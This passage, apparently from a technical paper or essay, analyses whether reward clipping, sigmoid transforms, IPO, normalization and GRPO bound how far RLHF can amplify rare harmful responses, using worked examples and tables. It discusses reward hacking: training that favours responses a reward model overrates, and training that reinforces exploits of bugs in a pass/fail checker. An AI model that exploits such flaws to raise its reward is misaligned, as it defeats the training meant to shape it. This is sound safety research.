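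Suppose the ceiling is at the 99th percentile of the base policy's rewards for a prompt. Then q is 0.01, and no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy. A harm with a base rate of 10^(−6) stays below 10^(−4). A response that the reward model greatly overrates can only tie with the highest-scoring 1% of the base policy's responses, so training divides the gain in probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

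An interval with a floor a satisfies both limits at once, and a single formula covers them:

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 1 / (q + (1 − q)·exp(−(c − a)/β)).

For an interval two units wide with q = 0.01, this gives 6.9 at β = 1 and 99.5 at β = 0.2. The first value depends mostly on the interval's width, and the second mostly on the share at the ceiling.

The next table gives the largest density ratio under the exact tilt for two reward ceilings when the base policy's rewards are standard normal. The ceilings are 2.33, the 99th percentile, and 6, which one base response in a billion reaches.

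| β | Ceiling at 2.33 | Ceiling at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 245 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 45 million |
| 0.1 | 75 | 410 million |
| 0.01 | 97 | 950 million |

At β = 0.2, clipping the reward at 2.33 reduces the share of responses scoring above 6 from 16% to about one in 19 million.

In the three-response example where C scored 50, a ceiling of 2 leaves A's reward at 1 and gives both B and C a reward of 2. B and C together make up 30% of the base policy's output, so training can make C at most 3.3 times as likely as it was under the base policy. At β = 1, C's probability is 0.18%, and B, at 54%, is now more likely than A. As β shrinks further, B approaches 99.7% and C approaches 0.33%.

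#### Rewards of 0 or 1

Many training runs on mathematics and code use a program instead of a reward model. The program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0, so every correct answer reaches the ceiling and q is the base policy's success rate on the problem. OpenRLHF's example recipe for mathematics has a KL coefficient of 10^(−5), so the limit based on the interval's width is exp(100,000). But if the base policy solves a problem 20% of the time, no response to it can become more than five times as likely under the exact tilt.

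Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's responses exploits a bug in the checker. On that problem, training can raise the share of exploits to at most one in 2,000. On a problem that the base policy solves without the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, exploits are half of the responses that pass, so training can raise them to half of the output.

The limit also disappears if β is exactly 0. The KL penalty makes the tilt keep the base policy's proportions among responses tied at the ceiling. Without it, every policy that stays within the top 1% gets the highest possible clipped reward, including one that always gives the same harmful response. Both OpenRLHF and TRL allow a KL coefficient of 0, and they don't load a reference model when it is set to 0.

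### The limiting policy is a quantilizer

As β goes to 0, responses below the ceiling lose all their weight relative to those at the ceiling. With a ceiling at the 99th percentile, the tilt becomes the base policy restricted to its top 1% of responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Jessica Taylor had already proposed this kind of policy, called a quantilizer, as a safer alternative to maximizing a score. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks options by an explicit score and picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution.

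The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits such damage without anyone having to list the possible kinds. It never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. For a 0.1-quantilizer, that is at most ten times. Setting the cost to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise gives the limit on harm rates, but the inequality also covers harms of different severity.

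A quantilizer also gets the highest expected score of any policy that respects the cap. If no response may become more than 1/q times as likely, the best policy makes the highest-scoring responses 1/q times as likely until their total probability reaches 1, which happens after the top share q. *when to use quantilization* cites a related argument by V Kosoy that quantilizers give the best lower bound on true value if the score can leave out any cost whatsoever.

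According to the page, we can trust the base distribution because people who specify a reward may forget some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The corresponding assumption for a language model is that the base policy rarely does anything terrible. If the base policy causes a harm 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause it every time.

At larger values of β, the tilt of a clipped reward is a mixture of quantilizers with thresholds at or below the ceiling, which also explains why the density ratio is at most 1/q at every β. A developer can get the limiting policy without training by sampling from the base policy until a response reaches the ceiling. For q = 0.01 this takes 100 samples on average, and the 1/q bound then holds exactly.

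### Ceilings out of reach

If no base response reaches the ceiling, q is 0 and the bound of 1/q is infinite. That leaves only the earlier bound based on the median reward, which is weak when the ceiling is high. For example, if a reward model scores ordinary responses between −3 and 3, a ceiling of 10 changes none of their scores, and an overrated response can still score 7 points above the best of them. At β = 0.5, training would then multiply the odds of the overrated response relative to that ordinary one by about 1.2 million.

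A ceiling that only the harmful responses reach is no better. In the three-response example, a ceiling of 10 affects only C. Then p and q are both 0.001, so p/q is 1 and C's probability has no limit under the inequality. C gets 84% of the probability at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.5. The ceiling has to be low enough that many harmless responses reach it along with any harmful ones.

Developers can check this by sampling. If 100 of 10,000 base-policy responses to a prompt reach the ceiling, then q is at least 0.0084 with 95% confidence, so the factor is at most about 120. Developers don't need to know the reward model's highest possible score. But if none of the 10,000 responses reaches the ceiling, the sample gives no lower limit above zero for q, and so no upper limit for 1/q.

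#### One ceiling for every prompt

The share q is defined for a single prompt, but the libraries' fixed intervals apply one ceiling to all prompts. A reward model's scores can shift arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, so the same ceiling can be strict on one prompt and have no effect on another. Suppose the base policy's rewards on three prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2, 0 and −2, and the ceiling is 2.33 for all three.

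| Mean reward | Base responses at the ceiling | Limit on the density ratio | Limit on a harm with base rate 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.7 | 0.0000027 |
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 |
| −2 | 0.00076% | 130,000 | 0.13 |

The arbitrary shift alone could explain why the three means differ, even if the base policy answers all three prompts equally well. If the means instead reflect real difficulty, the guarantee is weakest on the prompts that the base policy handles worst. Averaging over the prompts hardly helps, since nearly all of the average limit comes from the prompt with a mean of −2. On the prompt with a mean of 2, more than a third of the responses tie at the ceiling, so training cannot favour the best of them.

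Setting a separate ceiling for each prompt, at a chosen percentile of the base policy's rewards, gives the same factor for every prompt. But locating that percentile requires sampling and scoring enough base-policy responses to every training prompt.

### Why a moving interval gives no guarantee

Fu and colleagues' interval, μ ± s, would be strict if μ and s were fixed at the mean and standard deviation of the base policy's rewards on each prompt. If those rewards were normally distributed, 16% of the base policy's responses would reach the ceiling, so no response could become more than 6.3 times as likely at any positive β. The problem is that μ and s are updated with the trained policy's rewards, although this makes the interval look stricter than a fixed one by keeping it close to the policy's current scores.

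As training raises the policy's average reward, the ceiling rises with it. Responses that used to tie at the ceiling get different rewards again, and the policy can gain reward by moving towards the higher-scoring ones. The share q of the base policy's responses that reach the ceiling shrinks, so 1/q grows.

For simplicity, suppose training proceeds in rounds. In each round, μ and s stay fixed until the policy reaches the exact tilt, and are then recomputed from that policy's rewards. Suppose also that the base policy's rewards have a standard normal distribution and that β is very small.

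| Round | Ceiling, μ + s | Base responses at the ceiling | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.36% | 280 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 0.052% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 3.79 | 0.0074% | 13,500 |

Each round keeps roughly the top 15% of the previous round's responses. The policy is still a quantilizer of the base policy, but its share q shrinks about sevenfold each round. If the reward model gives top scores to a harm with a base rate of one in a million, the harm rate passes 1% in the fifth round. With a long-memory running average, the ceiling rises more slowly, but it keeps rising as long as the policy's rewards stay above the historical mean.

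The transformed reward is bounded at every step. But the proof of the 1/q limit requires training to approach the tilt of a single fixed function u, and here u changes whenever the policy does. Even if μ and s eventually settle, the final ceiling depends on the path training took, so nobody can calculate q in advance.

The width of the interval still gives some protection. When clipping follows standardization, the transformed reward has a range of 2δ at every step, so a policy that exactly optimizes the current objective has a density ratio of at most exp(2δ/β). This limit is weak when β is small, and μ and s may change again before training reaches one step's optimum. Without standardization, the range is 2ks, and s can grow with the spread of the policy's rewards. Zheng and colleagues observed that in ordinary PPO training the rewards drifted from their original distribution and developed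 a long tail, the kind of change that raises both μ and s. When Fu and colleagues trained with their running interval, the proxy reward kept rising while the model's win rate against its starting point fell.

A moving reference policy weakens a fixed interval in a similar way. TRL's RLOO trainer has an option, off by default, that blends the current policy into the reference policy every 512 steps, so the KL penalty measures drift from the latest blend. Capping rewards at the 99th percentile of that blend's rewards limits the density ratio to 100 relative to the blend, but these factors can multiply with each reference update. Two updates could allow a factor of 10,000 relative to the original base policy, and three could allow a factor of a million.

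## Do sigmoid and log-sigmoid transformations supply the bound?

Clipping ignores every difference above its ceiling, whereas sigmoid functions flatten high scores gradually. The two in common use start from the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a response would beat a reference response to the same prompt:

P(y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference reward. Training on the raw reward amounts to maximizing the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which equal r(y) − r_ref and have no floor or ceiling. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation uses log P, which has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. The centred sigmoid uses P itself, which lies between 0 and 1. Both therefore cap the density ratio, but the log-sigmoid's cap depends on how many base responses beat the reference.

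### Conditioning on a good response

Wang and colleagues derive log P from a simple goal: the trained model should respond as the base policy would if somebody kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the base policy conditioned on a good response gives y with a probability proportional to π0(y)·P(good | y). To make the strength of this selection adjustable, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β:

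target(y) ∝ π0(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

The exponential tilt is proportional to π0(y)·exp(u(y)/β), so it matches the target if u(y) = log P(good | y). Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability σ(r(y) − r_ref), which gives

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

At β = 1, drawing responses from the base policy until one wins a comparison with the reference would produce this policy without any training. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response would have to win ten independent comparisons in a row.

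Far below the reference, u is almost exactly r − r_ref, so training treats poor responses as it would with the raw reward. At the reference, u is −0.69, and above it u levels off towards 0. Of the two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training with u multiplies the odds of the better one relative to the other by 1.01 at β = 1 and 1.09 at β = 0.1, compared with ten and ten billion with the raw reward.

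The reference has to suit what the reward model measures. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for the helpfulness reward they used the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on each prompt, which they recommend as a default. They sampled 64 base responses per prompt, then trained one model to predict the mean score from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean.

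### The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor

Since log P goes to minus infinity as the score falls, the reward range Δ is infinite and the bound exp(Δ/β) says nothing. The one-sided inequality still works. The ceiling is 0, and a response level with the reference has a transformed reward of −log 2. If a share q of the base policy's responses score at least as high as the reference, then

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 2^(1/β)/q.

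At β = 0.1, the limit on amplification is 1,024/q. With the reference at the 85th percentile, q is 0.15 and the limit is about 6,800, so a harm with a base rate of one in a million would stay below about 0.7%. With the reference at the median, q is 0.5 and the limit is 2,048, which would keep the same harm below about 0.2%.

Treating the transformed reward as ten comparisons in a row gives a tighter limit. The density ratio of y is the probability that y wins all ten, divided by the probability that a random base response does. The first probability is at most 1 and the second is Z, so the ratio is at most 1/Z. If the base policy's scores have a standard normal distribution, 1/Z is about 280 when the reference is at the 85th percentile and 35 when it is at the median. The general limit is much larger because it assumes only an even chance of winning each comparison for every response above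 the reference. Developers can estimate Z by averaging P^(1/β) over samples from the base policy. Every term in that average is between 0 and 1, so rare, enormous values can't distort it.

Both limits depend on a sensible reference. If the predicted 85th percentile is one standard deviation too high, only about 2% of base responses beat it, and the general limit rises to about 49,000. Using a canned refusal as the reference doesn't fix q, the share of base responses that beat the reference, so developers have to measure q for each prompt. If the base policy's answers to a dangerous request hardly ever beat a refusal on harmlessness, q is tiny and the limit is very large.

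Another difference is that clipping's limit of 1/q holds at every positive β. The log-sigmoid can still rise above the reference by up to log 2, and a small enough β magnifies even that increase. As β goes to 0, the tilt concentrates on the highest-scoring response, whether or not it is harmful.

The missing floor matters when the reward model underrates a good response. If it scores a correct answer 5 points below the reference, training at β = 0.1 divides the odds of that answer, relative to a response that scores the same as the reference, by about 5 × 10^18.

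### The centred sigmoid has both

Fu and colleagues train on P itself, a method they call Preference as Reward. By default, they draw ten reference responses per prompt from the base policy and average the ten sigmoids, though a single reference worked about as well in their tests.

The sigmoid reward lies between 0 and 1 whether it uses one reference response or ten, so the density ratio between the trained and original policies stays between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove both limits for any reward or preference probability between 0 and 1 in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. At β = 0.1, a response's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of 22,026. If the correct answer scores 5 points below the reference response, the centred sigmoid divides its odds relative to a response that scores the same as the reference by about 140, compared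 with about 5 × 10^18 for the log-sigmoid.

Wu and colleagues use the inequality to study learning from few comparisons. Every possible optimum stays within a fixed factor, exp(1/β), of the base policy, so their algorithm can follow its current best estimate of people's preferences without a bonus for exploring uncertain responses. Their limit on the algorithm's cumulative shortfall contains the same factor.

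A reference at the base policy's median gives a sharper upper limit. Half of the base responses then have a transformed reward of at least 0.5, and the ceiling is only 0.5 higher, so

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 2·exp(1/(2β)).

If a share q of base responses score at least as high as the reference, the sigmoid transformation limits amplification to a factor of exp(1/(2β))/q. For a median reference (q = 1/2) and β = 0.1, this limit is 297. If scores are also standard normal, the true maximum is about 26.

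Averaging over many references drawn from the base policy gives a better limit still. The reward then approaches the probability that y beats a random base response. Two random base responses are equally likely to beat each other, so this reward averages exactly 1/2 under the base policy. The exponential function is convex, so the average of exp(u/β) is at least exp(1/(2β)). Therefore

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ exp(1/β)/exp(1/(2β)) = exp(1/(2β)),

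or 148 at β = 0.1. Drawing a new reference each time a prompt comes up has the same effect, since training maximizes the average reward. A single reference fixed for each prompt is less reliable: on one prompt in 100, fewer than 1% of base responses will beat it, and the sharper limit will be above 14,800. The limit of 22,026 holds even then, whereas the log-sigmoid has no such fallback.

The three-response example where C scores 50 shows how much the reference matters. The base policy's median score is 1 (response A), and its 85th percentile is 2 (response B). At β = 0.1, the tilts are as follows.

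| Transformed reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 2 | 0.1% | 22.6% | 77.3% |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 1 | 4.6% | 88.6% | 6.8% |
| Centred sigmoid, reference 2 | 13.4% | 57.9% | 28.7% |
| Centred sigmoid, reference 1 | 18.1% | 78.0% | 3.8% |
| Clipped at 2 | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Lowering the reference from 2 to 1 cuts C's share to about one-eleventh of its previous value with the log-sigmoid and about one-seventh with the centred sigmoid. The lower reference puts A and B higher on the curve, so C's transformed reward exceeds theirs by less.

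Other S-shaped functions have similar limits, with constants that depend on their height and position. Fu and colleagues also tested the hyperbolic tangent of r − r_ref, which runs from −1 to 1. Its range is 2, twice the sigmoid's, so its range bound at β = 0.1 equals the centred sigmoid's at β = 0.05. They also tried a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right. It is almost 0 at the reference, so nearly all of its rise lies above the reference, and the one-sided limit is nearly exp(1/β)/q, compared with exp(1/(2β))/q for the centred sigmoid.

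### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already used the average probability of winning as the reward in identity preference optimization (IPO). They consider a family of objectives that maximize the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus a KL penalty, where y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y beats y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is equivalent to that of ordinary RLHF. IPO instead sets Ψ(P) = P.

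The reason for the change is that log-odds grow without bound as the probability of winning approaches 100%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as one from 50% to 91%, and a response that always wins gets infinite reward, which no finite penalty can offset.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that are equally likely under both the base policy and the comparison policy, and people always prefer the first. With log-odds, the optimal policy never gives the second response, whatever β is. With IPO, the two average winning probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, because each response ties with itself. The penalty is then effective again, and the optimal policy gives the first response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

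In practice, IPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. For each pair, it computes the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the other, and a squared loss pulls the logarithm of that factor towards 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, the target factor is 148. Direct preference optimization (DPO), an earlier method that also skips the reward model, has no finite target for a response that always wins. In a toy experiment with three responses, where each pair was always judged the same way, DPO converged to always giving the winner at every β, while IPO stayed close to the base policy when β was large.

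However, IPO's loss does not inherit the bound. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that it constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each comparison, so multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves give an example in which the base policy has three responses and the data compare only the first two, so the third can have any probability below 1. Their proof that the optimum is unique assumes that the comparisons cover everything the base policy can produce. A harmful response that the base policy gives once in a billion times will almost certainly be missing from the data, so the loss will not constrain its probability.

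Jiang and colleagues add a term that rewards the policy for keeping the probability of the base model's training examples high. This discourages the policy from abandoning ordinary responses, but it does little to prevent a rare harm. Halving every ordinary response's probability and giving the other half of the output to one harmful response reduces the term's contribution to the objective by at most log 2, or 0.69, times the term's weight, however rare that response was.

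#### When the opponent also learns

Some methods compare the policy with a moving opponent. Nash learning from human feedback trains two policies against each other to produce the response people would prefer, with a KL penalty on each for leaving the base policy. At equilibrium the two policies are identical, and both equal the base policy tilted by a reward, which is the probability that a response beats one from the equilibrium policy. That reward still lies between 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues' limit of exp(1/β) applies. A moving opponent therefore weakens the guarantee less than a moving clipping interval does, at least once training reaches equilibrium. The sharper limit of exp(1/(2β)) no longer follows, because base responses may win far less than half of their comparisons against a stronger opponent.

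*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a separate argument for this approach when people disagree. It measures a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, while RLHF's is exponentially worse when the policy must stay near the base policy. This result is about average utility, so it doesn't apply directly to rare harms.

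### Adding up several rewards

Developers often want responses that are good in several ways at once, such as helpful and harmless. If the judgements on each property are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, so Wang and colleagues add the log-sigmoids:

u(y) = Σ log σ(r_i(y) − r_ref,i).

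They compare a response that beats the references on both properties 90% of the time with one that wins 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same summed raw reward, so training on that sum favours neither. With summed log-sigmoids, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and about 390 at β = 0.1.

The log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound is useful when rewards for several properties are summed, because failing one property badly incurs a penalty that no success on the others can offset. Summed centred sigmoids do allow this offsetting. A response that is certain to win on helpfulness and certain to lose on harmlessness scores 1 + 0, the same total as a response that matches the reference on both, which scores 0.5 + 0.5.

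The ceiling of the summed log-sigmoids is still 0, but Z can become tiny. If a share q of the base policy's responses match or beat all n references at once, the limit is

π*(y)/π0(y) ≤ 2^(n/β)/q.

If each reference is the median score and the scores are independent under the base policy, q is 2^(−n) for n properties. At β = 0.1, the limit is then 2,048 for one property, 4.2 million for two and 8.6 billion for three. In their RLHF runs with two properties, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile and the harmlessness reference at the median. If those scores were independent, q would be 1/8 and the limit would be 8.4 million at β = 0.1.

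With independent standard normal scores and two median references, the true maximum amplification is about 1,200, far below the general limit. But helpfulness and harmlessness tend to conflict, and Wang and colleagues observed that the two rewards were anti-correlated in their base policy. In the extreme case, where one score is always the negative of the other and both references are 0, σ(r)·σ(−r) never exceeds 1/4. At β = 0.1, Z is then at most 4^(−10), and a rare response that both reward models greatly overrate can become a million times as likely. Such a response is harder to find than one overrated by a single model, unless the two models share a flaw.

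*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related function for combining rewards, modeled on economists' utility functions, in which each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last. The function is linear below a threshold. In the paper's best setting, the slope there is 2, which doubles the penalty for poor responses, and above the threshold the function is log(r − threshold + 1).

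This function resembles the log-sigmoid but has no ceiling. The weight exp(u/β) grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially, so at β = 0.1 a response 50 points above the threshold has a weight of 51^10, or about 10^17, compared with 10^217 for the raw reward. A large enough error can still produce any density ratio. Raising the parameter that controls how quickly returns diminish above its chosen value would create a ceiling, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied the function only to harmlessness and added the raw helpfulness reward, so the total would still be unbounded.

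### Comparing the functions

In the table, q is the share of base responses that match or beat the reference (for a sum, all the references). The last column assumes β = 0.1 and median references. For the sum, it also assumes independent scores.

| Transformed reward | Floor | Ceiling | Range bound | One-sided bound | Smallest bound at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, r | None | None | None | None | None |
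| Log-sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref) | None | 0 | None | 2^(1/β)/q | 2,048 |
| Centred sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref) | 0 | 1 | exp(1/β) | exp(1/(2β))/q | 297 |
| Probability of beating a random base response | 0 | 1 | exp(1/β) | exp(1/(2β)) | 148 |
| Sum of two log-sigmoids | None | 0 | None | 4^(1/β)/q | 4.2 million |

The last column compares the functions at equal β, but equal β does not mean equally strong optimization. Near the reference, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 1/2 and the centred sigmoid a slope of 1/4, so at β = 0.1 they have the same effect as the raw reward at β = 0.2 and β = 0.4, respectively. To match the centred sigmoid there, the log-sigmoid needs β = 0.2. With a median reference, the log-sigmoid then limits amplification to 64, compared with 297 for the centred sigmoid.

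Developers who switch to a transformed reward are likely to lower β to recover the lost optimization strength. Wang and colleagues did so to compare policies at similar KL divergences. For helpfulness, they used β values from 0.088 to 0.285 with the raw reward and from 0.020 to 0.140 with the log-sigmoid. Halving β squares the factor 2^(1/β), which rises from about a thousand at β = 0.1 to about a million at β = 0.05.

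## Does normalizing the reward supply the bound?

Reward models differ in scale, so developers often normalize their scores before training. The usual method, standardization or "whitening", subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts no upper bound on the reward. Replacing each score with its rank among the base policy's responses does bound the reward, and it limits the density ratio to about 1/β, far below exp(1/β).

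### Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation

If the mean and standard deviation stay fixed throughout training, standardizing the reward only rescales β. Subtracting the mean leaves the tilt unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. With a standard deviation of 4, training on standardized rewards at β = 0.05 has the same optimum as training on raw rewards at β = 0.2.

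An unbounded reward therefore stays unbounded after normalization. In the three-response example where C scores 50, the rewards have a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of 1.61 under the base policy, so the standardized rewards of A, B and C are −0.2, 0.4 and 30.3. At β = 1, C still gets nearly all the probability.

Standardizing the reward with the base policy's mean and standard deviation limits how high a response can score. A response with base probability p can score at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, because its own extreme score inflates the standard deviation. But this limit is about 32 for a one-in-a-thousand response and 1,000 for a one-in-a-million response, so it is loosest for the rarest responses, which are the ones a harm bound has to control.

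Standardization can also follow a step that removes an existing bound. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Training used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or its safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then applied the logit, the inverse of the sigmoid, and whitened (standardized) the result to increase stability and balance the reward against the KL penalty. The logit turns scores of 0.9, 0.999 and 0.999999 into 2.2, 6.9 and 13.8, so the bounded score becomes unbounded, and whitening only rescales it.

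Meta used a β of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, the optimal tilt multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(100), or about 3 × 10^43, for each standard deviation between their rewards. The runs lasted only 200 to 400 iterations, so they probably stopped far short of that optimum.

### Normalizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for every prompt at every step. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It remains in use: *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) pairs it with a KL penalty towards a frozen base policy. For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses from the current policy and gives response i the score

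A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training then raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers that of responses with negative ones.

These scores do have a ceiling. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so if one response lies x above the mean, the other G − 1 lie a total of x below it. The squared deviations then add up to at least x² + x²/(G − 1), which makes the sample standard deviation at least x√G/(G − 1). Therefore

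A_i ≤ (G − 1)/√G,

which is 2.47 for groups of 8 and 7.88 for groups of 64. Some versions divide the squared deviations by G instead of G − 1, which raises the ceiling to √(G − 1), or 2.65 and 7.94. A response reaches the ceiling when all the others tie, whether it beats them by 0.001 or by a million.

Normalizing the reward limits how much one response can influence one update, but it doesn't bound a fixed reward. A correct answer's normalized reward is 2.47 when it is the only correct one among eight, 0.94 when four are correct, 0.35 when seven are, and 0 when all are. As with moving clip ranges, the function that training maximizes changes with the policy, so the effects of small updates can keep adding up.

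#### Pass/fail rewards

Suppose a checker returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the current policy passes with probability s. The rewards have mean s and standard deviation √(s(1 − s)). Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, in a large group, the normalized reward is √((1 − s)/s) for a success and −√(s/(1 − s)) for a failure.

| Success rate s | Score of a success | Score of a failure | Gap |
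|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 |
| 0.01% | 100 | −0.01 | 100 |

Training reinforces rarer successes more strongly. If nearly all the passing responses to a difficult problem exploit a bug in the checker, training strongly reinforces those exploits.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same effect as a change of objective. Without a KL penalty, plain reinforcement learning maximizes the average over prompts of the success rate s, while large-group GRPO maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√s). The slope of this arcsine function is about 10 at a 1% success rate and 2 at 50%. If the model can represent any policy, passing every time maximizes both objectives. The normalization therefore affects the optimum mainly by changing how the reward is weighted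 against the KL penalty.

The extra push is weaker in small groups. In a group of 8, no success can score above 2.65, however rare success is. At a success rate of 0.01%, most groups contain no successes, so every score in them is zero and they contribute nothing to the update. When a group contains exactly one success, the push towards success is noisy because it depends on a single response, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows.

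Mroueh also analyses what happens when an exact KL penalty accompanies these scores. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round reaches the optimum for scores computed from the previous round's success rate, s. If the base policy passes with probability q, the odds of success after the round are

q/(1 − q) · exp(1/(β·√(s(1 − s) + ε))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take q = 1% and β = 1. The ordinary tilt of a 0-or-1 reward multiplies the odds by 2.7, which gives a success rate of 2.7%. With the normalized scores, the first round already reaches 99.6%. Failures are now rare, so the gap between the two scores widens again and the next round pushes harder still. Only ε stops this growth: at ε = 10^(−5), the gap can reach 316. With a much stronger penalty, β = 5, the success rate settles at 3.1%, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary tilt.

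The earlier limit for 0-or-1 rewards survives: no response can become more than 1/q times as likely.

#### Where GRPO settles

Mroueh's analysis assumes an exact KL penalty, but the penalty in GRPO behaves differently. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out its stationary policies, meaning those that are already optimal for the scores they themselves produce. Any response that such a policy gives with positive probability satisfies

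π(y) = π0(y) / (1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β).

Here A(y) is the expected normalized score of y when the other responses in its group come from π, and Ā is the average of A over responses from π. An exponential tilt would replace the fraction with exp(A(y)/β)/Z.

The difference comes from how GRPO estimates the KL divergence. For each sampled response, it computes w − log w − 1, where w = π0(y)/π(y). Its average over responses from π equals KL(π‖π0). But GRPO differentiates the expression while treating the samples as fixed, and the result is the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π), which averages log(π0/π) over the base policy's responses. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether the designers intended this.

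The reverse divergence penalizes a policy for abandoning the base policy's common responses, but barely penalizes it for making a rare response common. Suppose a policy gives one particular response half the time, though the base policy gives it only once in a million samples, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its ordinary KL divergence is 6.2, and its reverse divergence is 0.69. If the base policy gives that response only once in a trillion samples, the ordinary divergence rises to 13.1 and the reverse divergence stays at 0.69.

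The two formulas nearly agree for scores close to the average. When A(y) is 0.9β above the average, the exponential factor is about 2.5 and GRPO's factor is 10. At 0.99β above, the factors are about 2.7 and 100, and GRPO's factor grows without limit as A(y) approaches β above the average.

Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of a question with two possible answers. In the limit of large groups, the answer with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero base probability. In groups of two, the minimum is 1 − β. The table applies their formulas to a harmful answer with a base probability of 10^(−12) and the higher reward. The second column gives the ordinary tilt when the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for the other.

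| β | Ordinary tilt | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10^(−12) | 10^(−6) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 × 10^(−12) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10^(−8) | 90% | 99.0% |
| 0.04 | 6.7% | 96% | 99.8% |

The last row uses the coefficient that was the default in Hugging Face's TRL library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper. The bound exp(Δ/β) fails in every row. With Δ = 1 and β = 1, the bound is a factor of 2.7, but large-group GRPO settles at a factor of 500 billion.

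Dropping the division by the standard deviation does not restore the bound on its own. If a rare harm has a reward Δ above everything else, the same stationarity condition implies that it makes up at least 1 − β/Δ of the output in large groups, so a bounded reward offers little protection when the penalty is the reverse divergence. Vojnovic and Yun show that weighting each penalty term by the new policy's probability of the response divided by the sampling policy's restores the ordinary KL divergence. With this change alone, the stationary policy is an exponential tilt by A(y). Since A(y) is bounded in finite groups, this supplies a bound, but for groups of 8 at β = 0.04 it is above 10^53. Dropping the division and reweighting the penalty together recover the tilt by the raw reward, along with the harm bound if that reward is bounded.

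These stationary policies indicate where the training objective leads, but real runs may never reach them. The conditions also hold if π(y) is zero, and a run that never samples a one-in-a-trillion response gets no direct signal to raise its probability. Vojnovic and Yun also leave out GRPO's limit on the size of each step.

### Normalizing across a batch

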